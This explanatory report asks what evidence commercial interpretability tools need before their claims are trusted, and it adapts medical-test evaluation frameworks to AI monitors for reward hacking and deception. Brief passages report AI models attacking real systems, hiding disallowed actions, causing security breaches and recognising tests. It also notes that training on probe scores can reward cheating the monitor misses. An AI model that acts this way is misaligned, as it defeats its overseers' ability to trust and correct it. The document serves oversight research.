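# What evidence a commercial interpretability tool needs before its claims are trusted

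## Interpretability products and what their sellers claim

An interpretability tool reports on an AI model's internal computation, not only its outputs. University and company laboratories developed the underlying methods as research, and since about 2024 startups have also sold them as software and services to organisations that build or use AI models. A typical product records numbers from inside a language model while it runs and returns a statement that people can understand, such as that the model is representing a certain concept or cheating on its task. Developers can use such statements to decide whether to release a model, when to interrupt it and how to retrain it. A wrong statement can lead to a wrong decision, and the buyer often has no other way to look inside the model and catch the error. How much evidence a buyer should demand depends on how the tool works and exactly what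 the seller claims it does.

### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, which a stack of layers then updates using the lists for earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They change with every input, while the model's weights are parameters set by training that stay fixed while the model runs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe activations as rich in information about the model's computation but opaque to a human reader. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

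Input attribution, the oldest and simplest way of explaining an output, assigns each part of the input a share of the responsibility for it. One method deletes a passage and records how far the probability of the output falls. If a loan-screening model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.90 on a full application and 0.55 without the sentence about a missed payment, that sentence scores 0.35. Faster methods use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each input number changes. A single backward calculation through the network produces the gradients for every token. The scores show which words affected the output but not how the model used them. Deleting a passage can also leave a text so odd that the model processes the rest differently.

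A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property such as cheating or deception. Its developer gathers examples with and without the property, records the activations at some layer, and fits a weighted sum, score = w·a + b, where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The probe raises a flag when the score passes a chosen threshold. One recipe sets w to the average activation on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones. The startup Goodfire used this recipe on simple synthetic code examples in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) to find a signal that accompanies cheating. Probes take little enough compute to run on every token a model produces. However, fitting picks up whatever separates the two sets of examples, so if the cheating transcripts also happen to be longer, the probe may detect length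 instead of cheating.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem, which is that a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. An SAE is a network trained to split activations into many features, few of them active at a time. In the standard form, an encoder turns the activations a into feature strengths f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation â. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ·Σ|fᵢ|. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many features active, and λ sets the balance between them. People or another model then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's analysis of its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion" as examples of such labels. The training objective doesn't check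 these labels, so even a natural-sounding one remains a hypothesis about the feature.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a behaviour. For example, a competent model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A circuit explanation would identify the components that detect the repeated "John", those that suppress it as a candidate, and those that copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers test the explanation by switching components off, or replacing their activations with ones recorded on another sentence, and checking whether the completion changes as predicted. Of the five approaches, this one gives the most detailed explanation, but it takes a great deal of work for one narrow behaviour.

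The newest tools translate activations into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two language models together. One writes a description of an activation, the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. The descriptions read like plausible interpretations and became more informative during training. The training objective does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked its main cases with independent methods. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which surfaces concepts that a model is poised to put into words, including some that never appear in its output. The lens averages gradients over many positions in text. Three months later, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits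 Updates* that some positions contribute gradients noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their revised lens groups similar activations, largely discards the groups that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. They present the work as preliminary, but it shows that two versions of one tool can give different readings of the same model.

### Sensitivity and false positive rate

Scoring any of these tools requires a reference standard, the best available independent judgment of what is true. Suppose a company has 100 records of an AI agent doing programming tasks. Two engineers read every record in full and conclude that the agent cheated in 20 and worked honestly in 80. A monitor that reads activations then flags 16 of the 20 cheating records and 4 of the 80 honest ones. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 16/20, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless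 cases it flags, is 4/80, or 5%.

If the company lowers the threshold for raising a flag, the monitor might catch 18 of the cheating runs while flagging 12 of the honest ones, for a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 15%. Either figure alone means little, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect sensitivity. Both figures also depend on the engineers having labeled the runs correctly. If they overlooked three instances of cheating that the monitor caught, the company would count those catches as false alarms. A full record is usually enough to establish whether an agent copied an answer key, but it is much harder to establish whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. A sensitivity figure for "deception" is therefore only as good as the method used to decide which cases were deceptive.

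### The market in late 2026

Goodfire is the best documented of the sellers. According to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in June 2024. McGrath had earlier co-founded the interpretability team at Google's DeepMind. Goodfire's first product, Ember, appeared that December. It let customers search for SAE features in Meta's openly available Llama models, use them to sort text, or turn them up or down to change the model's behaviour. Goodfire charged from $0.35 per million tokens for a small model to $1.90 for a large one. The company announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025 and a further round in February 2026.

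Goodfire's main product is now Silico, which has versions for language models, for the life sciences, and for robotics and vision. In September 2026 the company also published probes that detect reward hacking, which is when a model earns a training reward through a shortcut without doing the task. Goodfire claims that the probes can run in real time and that they catch cases a second AI model misses when it reads the first model's written reasoning.

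Guide Labs sells a related tool called Clarity. Contrary Research's profile, whose facts mostly date from 2024 and 2025, lists several smaller rivals: Tilde, which released an SAE-based product a week before Ember; Reticular, which specialises in protein models; and Wisent, whose activation filters need only small datasets and sacrifice some depth for speed.

The most prominent commercial arrangement so far began on 16 November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would study the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems from within. Three of them, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, are known for evaluating AI systems, and the fourth is Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Depending on the assessment, outsiders may see model checkpoints (saved copies from different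 stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. Goodfire will place researchers inside OpenAI and use its platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor training runs, debug them and improve alignment. The primary audience is OpenAI's research staff, though Goodfire will publish some findings.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, and the comparison with METR supports him. According to OpenAI's description, METR sets its own priorities within an agreed training run, while Goodfire supplies findings for OpenAI's staff to act on. This isn't improper, and such access may improve the tools. But using Goodfire's platform to study OpenAI's models is different from testing whether the platform's readings are right. OpenAI's choice of Goodfire is therefore good evidence that there is demand for the platform, but only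 weak evidence that its readings are accurate.

The financial ties also deserve a buyer's attention. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also backs Goodfire. OpenAI's rules for the embedded assessments cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which suggests that the company considers conflicts of interest a real problem.

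### Four kinds of claim

Sellers and researchers make four kinds of claims about what these tools can establish: what a model represents, why it acted as it did, whether it is misbehaving now, and whether a proposed change will fix a fault. Each kind needs different evidence because people use it to make different decisions.

Claims about what a model represents matter mostly for decisions about whether to release it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their text translations to look for awareness of testing, and found cases where the translations showed this awareness but the model's written output did not. A developer who learns this has reason to discount the model's good behaviour in those tests and to build more realistic ones before release. A claim that a model has no such hidden awareness would be more useful for a release decision, but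 is far harder to support. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that an investigator who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed it, and that nobody can say whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough to rule it out.

Explanations of why a model acted matter most after something has gone wrong. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing need for them at Anthropic, whose models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators often need to know which features of the situation drove the model's choice. The answer helps them choose a fix, since a confusing instruction and a bad habit learned in training need different remedies, and it can inform whether a suspended model goes back into service. Knowing what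 the model represented is not enough to answer this question, because a model can represent the idea that it is in a simulation without the idea influencing what it does next. To show influence, an investigator has to change the representation, or the part of the prompt that produced it, and see whether the action changes.

A tool sold to detect misbehaviour as it happens informs monitoring decisions about whether to stop a run, block an action or call in a human reviewer. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists automated safeguards and human review among the responses that monitoring can trigger, and warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. The two error rates are essential evidence for such a tool, because a busy monitor makes millions of decisions and nobody rechecks most of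 them. Evidence for a claim about representation cannot replace them. Goodfire supports its interpretation of the cheating signal partly with samples of internet text that activate it strongly, such as a passage on computers designed to do well on speed tests. These samples help to justify the label "cheating", but they give no estimate of how many cheating runs the monitor would miss.

The last kind of claim is a forecast that a particular change will remove a fault. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models together with the data and code used to train them, gave an example in September 2026. Goodfire worked on Ai2's preference training, a stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. According to Ai2, Goodfire predicted how this training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested targeted fixes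 that kept the broader gains in capability. Claims like this inform repair decisions, such as which data to remove and whether to ship the retrained model. They are also the easiest to check, at least for anyone who can afford to retrain the model. Outsiders can do this with Ai2's models because the data and code are public. A customer who rents access to a closed model has to trust the forecast or ask the developer to run the test. Ai2 supplied the materials for the project and published its account to showcase them, so its report is a partner's and not an independent check.

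### How mature is the science?

Specialists disagree about how well anyone understands the internals of large models. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had earlier helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI, published a 26,000-word essay arguing that neural networks may be much easier to understand than the field believed. His main example was Inception v1, an early image-recognition model. One of its neurons responds to both cars and cats, which researchers had taken as a sign of tangled, perhaps intractable, structure. Cammarata now argues that the neuron responds to a V shape that cars and cats share. If many such puzzles can be resolved in the same way, networks have a logic that people can understand, and researchers have been misreading it.

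*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes sharply divided reactions to the essay. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, that combinations of neurons remain an open question, and that technical results on modern language models were still to come. The essay still mattered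 commercially. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks with Goodfire.

The evidence so far favours the sceptics. A new interpretation of a neuron in an old image model is a reason to re-examine language models, but it does not yet show what researchers will find there. The dispute matters less to a buyer than the reactions suggest. Even if Hilton's figure is right, a probe can be a useful alarm, provided someone has measured its errors in the setting where the buyer will use it. Claims that an explanation is complete or that a model contains no hidden fault depend much more on the state of the science.

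Two of the largest research groups have narrowed their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Anthropic followed on 3 December 2026. Lindsey reports that its interpretability team, which had long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable parts, now puts more weight on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that developers have mostly monitored models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, which is becoming less effective as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported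 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than a predecessor's.

Anthropic runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey judges that methods which read activations are not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defence. That judgement covers Anthropic's own methods and does not settle how well any particular commercial probe works. However, it comes from a team that has full access to the models it studies and good reason to want the tools to succeed. A vendor who says that a reading of activations is enough to justify releasing a model is claiming more than that team does.

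## How regulators of medical tests separate accuracy from usefulness

Doctors often act on measurements they cannot check themselves, as when a surgeon decides whether to operate after a laboratory reports too much of some protein in a blood sample. Over several decades, health agencies and researchers have worked out what evidence should support such a report. They ask whether the test measures the substance correctly, whether the substance indicates the disease, and whether patients do better when their doctors have the result. A test can meet the first two requirements and still fail the third. Similarly, an interpretability tool used as a monitor may detect cheating reliably but provide no benefit, because the developer would have caught the same runs anyway.

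### The main frameworks

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention supported the development of the ACCE model between 2000 and 2004 to evaluate genetic tests. ACCE stands for analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and associated ethical, legal and social implications. The National Academies' *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (2017) defines analytic validity as a test's ability to detect the genetic variants of interest accurately and reliably, in specimens that represent the people doctors will test. Clinical validity is the test's ability to identify or predict the disorder. Clinical utility is the evidence that the test measurably improves outcomes compared with care without it. The ethical, legal and social implications include stigma, privacy, consent and the ownership of samples.

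Suppose a laboratory reads a gene variant without error, but only a third of the people who carry it ever fall ill, and no treatment exists for those who do. The test has excellent analytic validity, modest clinical validity and perhaps no clinical utility. ACCE breaks its four components into 44 questions, including how often the test fails to give a usable result and whether an effective remedy exists. According to *Introduction to ACCE*, the CDC's account, evaluators begin only after they have specified the disorder and the setting, such as cystic fibrosis in prenatal screening.

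The first three components carry over to interpretability under slightly different names. Analytical validity is how correctly and consistently a tool measures the intended internal property. Clinical-style validity is how well the reading tracks the model behaviour or risk that the user cares about, in the setting where the tool is used. Decision usefulness is whether decisions made with the tool turn out better than those made without it. The social questions also carry over. For example, if a monitor runs on customers' conversations, someone has to decide who may see the flagged ones.

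Fryback and Thornbury proposed an older, six-level framework in 1991, originally for medical imaging. Its main advantage over ACCE is that it divides usefulness into smaller steps: a result can change what a doctor thinks, what the doctor does, and what happens to the patient.

| Level | Question about a medical test | Question about a monitor for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Technical efficacy | Does the test measure accurately and reliably in the laboratory? | Does the monitor pick up the intended signal and give the same score on a repeat? |
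| Diagnostic accuracy | Does the result distinguish patients with the disease from those without it? | Do the flags separate cheating runs from honest ones? |
| Diagnostic thinking | Does the result change a doctor's estimate of the probability of disease? | Does a flag change what an engineer believes about the run? |
| Therapeutic efficacy | Does the result change the treatment? | Does the engineer stop the run or repair the task? |
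| Patient outcomes | Do patients who have the test fare better than similar patients who do not? | Does the finished model cheat less than one trained without the monitor? |
| Societal efficacy | Do the benefits to society justify the costs? | Do the benefits justify the computing, the staff time and any harm to others? |

Fryback and Thornbury recommended taking the levels in order, since a test that fails at a low level doesn't need the more expensive studies above it. Passing a low level doesn't guarantee passing a higher one. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* argues that radiology research rarely gets past the first two levels because researchers assume that a more accurate image leads to better treatment. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* has already adapted the hierarchy to commercial AI software that reads medical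 images.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published a version for software. Its *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017) divides evaluation into valid clinical association, analytical validation and clinical validation, and calls for more rigour where an error would do more damage. Valid clinical association means that the software's output has a well-founded link to the medical condition. Analytical validation shows that the software processes its input correctly and produces accurate, reliable and precise output. Clinical validation shows that using this output achieves the intended purpose in the target population and context of care.

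ACCE treats the link between a gene and a disease as part of clinical validity, while the IMDRF makes it a separate step. The separation suits interpretability well because a product may compute the strength of a sparse autoencoder feature perfectly, which is analytical validation, while the feature's label is still a hypothesis. In medicine, the manufacturer can often cite textbooks for the link, but the seller of an interpretability tool usually has to establish it from scratch.

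The IMDRF's draft *Clinical Evidence for IVD Medical Devices* (10 February 2026) defines terms for in vitro diagnostic (IVD) devices, which examine specimens taken from the body. Scientific validity is the association of an analyte, the substance a test measures, with a clinical condition or physiological state. Analytical performance is the device's ability to detect or measure the analyte. Clinical performance is its ability to give results that correlate with a particular condition or process, in accordance with its intended use, which covers the test's purpose, the people tested and the people who run it. The draft defines clinical evidence as all the information that supports these three, so that an assessor can judge whether the device is safe and achieves its intended use.

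In the same draft, predictive value is the probability that a person with a positive result has the condition, or that a person with a negative result does not. It depends on how common the condition is among the people tested, so according to the draft it is not an intrinsic property of the test. A seller therefore cannot quote one predictive value for all customers.

None of the draft's three pillars is a direct comparison of patients who had the test with patients who did not, though under the draft the evidence should still support any benefit the manufacturer states. In practice, different institutions assess accuracy and usefulness. *Beyond Accuracy* explains that manufacturers' submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly cover the first two Fryback-Thornbury levels, which may not satisfy the insurers who decide whether to pay for the test. A company that buys an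 interpretability tool has no regulator to check the first two levels and no insurer to ask about the rest, so it has to do both itself.

### What an American laboratory must establish

The most concrete medical requirements are the rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which govern laboratories in the United States. Their current text is in *Analytic Systems* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Under section 42 CFR 493.1253, a laboratory that introduces an unmodified test with FDA clearance or approval must show, before it reports any patient's result, that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and reportable range. It must also check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. A laboratory that modifies a test or develops its own must establish every characteristic in the following table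 that applies to the test.

| Characteristic | Meaning in a medical laboratory | Counterpart for an interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Closeness of the result to the true value | Agreement with a known answer, for example on a model in which researchers planted the property |
| Precision | Agreement between repeated measurements of one sample | Agreement between repeated analyses, including after refitting the tool from a different random start |
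| Analytical sensitivity | The smallest amount that the test can detect | The weakest or briefest internal signal that the tool can detect |
| Analytical specificity | Freedom from interference by other substances | Freedom from lookalikes, such as long transcripts or text that only mentions cheating |
| Reportable range | The span of values over which results are reliable | The scores, layers, input lengths and kinds of task over which the results hold |
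| Reference intervals | The values normally found in the laboratory's patient population | The scores that ordinary, harmless use of the buyer's own model produces |

"Sensitivity" is easy to misread because it has several meanings. In the laboratory it means the smallest detectable amount, while a monitor's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags. ACCE uses "analytic sensitivity" for the share of samples containing a mutation in which the test finds it. A buyer who sees the word in a vendor's report should ask for the numerator and the denominator.

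Most buyers of probes are in the position of the laboratory that modifies a test. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so the vendor or the customer has to refit the probe to the customer's model. The figures from the vendor's demonstration describe the original probe. They are a reason to expect the method can work, but the customer still needs a full set of measurements on the new probe.

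The CLIA rules on routine checks would be easy to apply to AI monitors. On each day of testing, a laboratory that runs a yes-or-no test must include one sample known to be positive and one known to be negative. Staff must handle these controls in the same way as patients' specimens, and the laboratory cannot report any results until the controls give acceptable ones. If a laboratory uses calibration material as a control, it must use a different batch from the one it used to set the cut-off. An AI monitor could similarly be run each day on one record known to show cheating and one known to be honest, neither of which the vendor used to choose the threshold. Two records are too few to measure an error rate, but the check can show when a software update has broken the monitor.

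### Two trials in which accuracy and usefulness came apart

Over 90% of women survive ovarian cancer if doctors find it at stage I, while five-year survival is 27% at stage III and 13% at stage IV. The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) tested whether screening for it saves lives. *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial's long-term results. Between 2001 and 2005, the researchers recruited 202,638 postmenopausal women aged 50 to 74. They randomly assigned a quarter of them to multimodal screening every year, a quarter to a yearly ultrasound scan, and half to no screening. Multimodal screening began with a blood test for the protein CA125. An algorithm looked for a rise above each woman's own baseline, and women at elevated risk had a repeat blood test and an ultrasound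 scan. Screening ended in 2011, and the researchers followed the women until June 2020, for a median of 16.3 years.

Multimodal screening found cancers earlier. The incidence of stage I cancer was 47.2% higher than in the unscreened group, and that of stage IV cancer was 24.5% lower. However, 296 of the 50,625 women in the multimodal group (58 per 10,000) died of ovarian or tubal cancer, compared with 619 of the 101,314 unscreened women (61 per 10,000), a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.58). The ultrasound group had 57 deaths per 10,000, which was not a significant reduction either. The combined incidence of stage III and IV cancer was only 10.2% lower in the multimodal group than in the unscreened group, with a margin of error that included no reduction at all. Menon and colleagues concluded that the reduction in advanced disease was too small to save lives, and that they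 could not recommend screening the general population.

The programme would have seemed a success if judged by the stage at which it found cancers. A vendor who shows that a probe detects reward hacking earlier in a training run is offering the same kind of evidence. Earlier detection is worth paying for only if the developer can use the extra time to change the finished model.

The second trial shows how a test can become more useful without becoming more accurate. Genomic Health's Oncotype DX test measures the activity of 21 genes in a breast tumour and returns a score from 0 to 100. Doctors already knew that a low score meant a low risk of recurrence and that a high score predicted a benefit from chemotherapy. Most patients score in between, and nobody knew whether chemotherapy helped them. *Adjuvant Chemotherapy Guided by a 21-Gene Expression Assay in Breast Cancer* (Sparano, Gray and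 colleagues, 2018) reports the results of TAILORx, a trial that registered 10,273 women with a common type of early breast cancer that had not spread to the lymph nodes under the arm. Under the guidelines of the time, all were candidates for chemotherapy. Women who scored 10 or less received hormone therapy alone, and those who scored 26 or more received chemotherapy as well. The trial randomly assigned the 6,711 women who scored 11 to 25 to one of these two treatments.

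Nine years later, 83.3% of the women assigned to hormone therapy alone were alive with no recurrence or new invasive cancer, compared with 84.3% of those also assigned to chemotherapy. Overall survival was 93.9% with hormone therapy alone and 93.8% with both. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recurrences, new cancers and deaths occurred in the two groups, was 1.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.24. The researchers had decided in advance that a ratio of 1.322 would be unacceptable. Most women with a middling score could therefore skip chemotherapy, though it had some benefit for women aged 50 or younger with scores from 16 to 25.

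One weakness is that 18.4% of the women assigned to chemotherapy did not follow their assignment, which tends to make two groups look alike. When Sparano and colleagues compared women by the treatment they actually received, the ratio rose to 1.14, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.31, still just inside the limit. The trial also did not measure how much chemotherapy helped the high scorers, because it assigned all of them to receive it. It did supply the missing evidence linking a score to an action. An AI company could copy the design by sending a random half of the runs with middling monitor scores to human reviewers, letting the other half continue, and comparing the results.

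A CDC working group on genetic tests, whose method the National Academies describe, seldom found direct evidence that a test improved outcomes. It usually had to build a chain of separate findings that the test is reliable, that it predicts the disease, that a positive result leads to some action, and that the action helps. Interpretability vendors will mostly have to argue in the same way. UKCTOCS showed that such a chain can lead to a wrong conclusion even when every step looks plausible.

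### The gap in American regulation

American law does not require a trial like TAILORx before a laboratory can offer a test, and for many tests it requires much less. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the main public health insurance programmes, also administer CLIA, under which they oversee how well laboratories perform their measurements. The FDA reviews tests that manufacturers sell to laboratories, including the evidence that the tests detect the disease. It also regarded laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself, as medical devices, but for decades it chose not to enforce most of its requirements for them.

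In May 2024 the FDA tried to close the gap by adding the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products. According to Haynes Boone's *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests*, the rule would have taken effect in five stages, and by 2028 most of these tests would have had to meet the same requirements as other devices, including clearance or approval before use. Laboratories objected that their tests were not devices and that Congress had given authority over them to CMS alone, and two trade associations sued. On 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas vacated the rule. According to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), the court found that the agency had exceeded its authority. The FDA did not appeal, and it removed the added words on 19 September 2025.

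AABB, an association that had opposed the rule, argued that it could burden laboratories, stifle innovation and compromise care. The main estimate in the FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) is that dropping the rule saves about $1.4 billion a year and forgoes benefits worth about $3.7 billion, although the ranges around these figures overlap and the savings could exceed the lost benefits. Extending CLIA would not easily replace the rule. CMS (2024) said in a joint statement with the FDA that it "does not have the expertise to assure that tests work".

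Federal rules under CLIA require a laboratory to show that its own test measures reliably, but no federal agency routinely checks beforehand whether the measurement reveals anything about a disease. Because of this gap, genomic tests developed at Duke University guided cancer treatment in trials before outside statisticians exposed errors in the underlying data. AI developers that build interpretability tools for their own use are in a similar position, but without any equivalent of CLIA. An outside auditor who receives readings from an in-house tool should therefore first ask for the basic reliability measurements that any American laboratory would have on file.

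In January 2026 the FDA also withdrew the guidance through which it had adopted the IMDRF's 2017 framework for software. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 7 January and Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) to 6 January, while McCarty (2026), in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, confirms it without giving a day. All three connect it with a more relaxed policy on digital health. The withdrawal does not change the IMDRF's own document, which the forum's February 2026 draft still lists among its sources. The three-part framework is still a sound way to organise evidence, but a vendor can no longer present it as the FDA's current advice.

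### How far the comparison carries over to AI models

Medical evidence can take many years to collect. UKCTOCS lasted 19 years from the first recruit to the end of follow-up, and TAILORx almost 12. Ovarian cancer remains much the same disease throughout such a trial, but AI developers may replace a model within weeks, and further training can shift the activations that a probe reads. Decade-long trials therefore cannot be required for AI, but they are seldom needed, because engineers can usually find out within days whether a flagged run involved cheating or whether a retrained model cheats less. CLIA requires laboratories to check calibration at least every six months, which is far too infrequent for AI. It also requires a check after a complete change of reagents, and this rule transfers better, with a new version of the model as the obvious counterpart. The IMDRF draft already expects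 more frequent re-verification for diagnostic software, whose makers change it often, and device regulators have rules for controlling such changes, but with interpretability tools the model being measured changes as well as the tool.

A second difference is that a blood sample contains the same amount of CA125 whether or not anyone measures it, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. Reading activations does not itself disturb a run, because the tool only copies numbers that the model computes anyway. But the model may recognise the test inputs as a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did, and error rates measured on those inputs may not hold in ordinary use. The developer may also train the model on the tool's readings, which rewards whatever keeps the score low, whether honest work or cheating that the probe misses. CLIA requires controls to go through the same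 process as patients' specimens, and evaluators could extend this rule by making test inputs look like normal traffic, so that the model is less likely to recognise them. Medical rules offer little help with the effects of training, so a buyer should ask whether anyone has used the tool's scores to train the model it now monitors.

Novel medical tests, like AI interpretability tools, often have no recognised reference standard. The IMDRF draft gives their makers several alternatives. They can compare the device with another well-documented method. If real specimens are scarce, they can use contrived samples, provided they show that these resemble human ones. Failing that, they can run a clinical study that compares the device with current practice. For AI software that finds patterns even trained experts cannot verify, the draft allows more weight on clinical results, such as sensitivity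 and predictive value, and less on the measurement itself.

Models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave are the counterpart of contrived samples, and anyone who tests a tool on them should likewise have to show that they resemble real cases. Relying on clinical results works for a monitor that detects cheating, because engineers can check its flags against the record of a run. It does not work for claims about what a model represents or intends, because the draft requires that criteria independent of the device define the condition. If the only evidence of an intention to deceive is another reading of activations, there are no such criteria. A vendor may still offer such a reading as a lead for investigators, but should not attach a sensitivity figure to it.

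When nobody knows which patients truly have a disorder, genetics laboratories report the diagnostic yield, the share of patients for whom the test produces a diagnosis. The National Academies point out that the numbers of true and false positives then remain unknown. A vendor may offer a similar figure, a count of "hidden behaviours discovered", but a tool that reports nonexistent behaviours would score well on it. The National Academies also found ACCE hard to apply to sequencing, which examines hundreds or thousands of genes at once, because the answers to many of its questions differ from gene to gene. A sparse autoencoder with thousands of labelled features poses the same problem. A buyer who intends to rely on three features needs figures for those three, and an average over all of them is of little use.

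Controlled experiments are much easier to run on AI models than on patients. Researchers cannot both screen a woman and leave her unscreened, which is part of the reason UKCTOCS needed 200,000 participants. A company can save a copy of its model and run it on the same 1,000 tasks with and without a monitor. It can also switch off the component that a tool identifies as the cause of a fault, or train a fault into the copy and check whether the tool detects it. Many of these experiments would be impossible or unethical on patients. Outputs usually vary at random between runs, so a single comparison proves little, but it is easy to repeat.

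This advantage has limits. A thousand runs of one model, like a thousand blood samples from one patient, give precise results about that model but little evidence about others. The IMDRF draft calls for evidence from representative and varied populations, which here would mean testing the tool on several models and many kinds of task. Copying also requires access to the model's weights, which customers of a closed model do not have. Evaluators cannot copy the engineers and managers who act on the readings, so they still need controlled comparisons of the kind used in medicine to find out whether those people make better decisions with the tool.

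The medical requirement that needs the least adaptation is that a test have a clear and worthwhile purpose before anyone measures its performance. Researchers at McMaster University, who advised Ontario on which genetic tests to pay for, made this their first criterion and recommended no further evaluation of tests that failed it. For promising tests with incomplete evidence, they allowed conditional coverage, under which the province would pay in some settings while researchers gathered more data. The IMDRF draft similarly requires manufacturers whose evidence does not support the stated use to either collect more evidence or narrow the use. A vendor who has tried a probe only on programming tasks has the same choice between testing it on customer-service conversations too and selling it as a monitor for programming.

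## Stating the claim and the decision it will inform

Before anyone evaluates an interpretability tool, the vendor has to turn its sales claim into a statement of intended use, covering what the tool reports, on which models and inputs, for whom, and for which decision. The statement should be specific enough that a test could show it to be false, unlike a slogan such as "see what your model is thinking". A vendor who writes the statement after testing can pick the uses in which the tool happened to do well.

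### The intended-use statement

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) lists the elements of a statement for medical software: the software's purpose, the disease, the patients, the users, the setting, the contraindications (cases in which nobody should use it), and the software's inputs, outputs and place in the doctor's workflow. The table adapts this list to an imaginary monitor for a software company's programming agent.

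| Field | What the vendor states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property reported | The internal signal and the conduct it should indicate | A direction in the activations that indicates copying an answer key, editing the tests, or writing code that works only on the tests |
| Models and versions | The exact model and the exact release of the tool | Release 3.2 of the agent's model, release 1.4 of the monitor |
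| Inputs | The tasks, languages and lengths that the vendor has tested | Python tasks with English instructions, up to 100,000 tokens |
| User | The person who acts on the reading | The engineer on duty |
| Decision | The choice that the reading informs | Whether to accept the agent's code without a human review |
| Threshold | The score that counts as positive | An average above 0.8 over any 200 tokens |
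| Action on a positive reading | What the user then does | Hold the code until an engineer has read the full record |
| Action on a negative reading | What the user then does | Accept the code, but read a random 1% of these records |
| Action on an unclear reading | What the user does with a borderline score or an untested kind of input | Have an engineer skim the record and decide |

The statement also needs expected error rates. Suppose the vendor adds that the monitor flags at least 80% of runs that contain the listed conduct and at most 2% of other runs. If engineers collect 100 cheating runs of the stated kind and the monitor flags 55, the claim is false for this use, because chance is very unlikely to explain so large a shortfall. This test could not refute a vaguer promise of "insight into reward hacking", which would be equally compatible with 55 flagged runs or 95.

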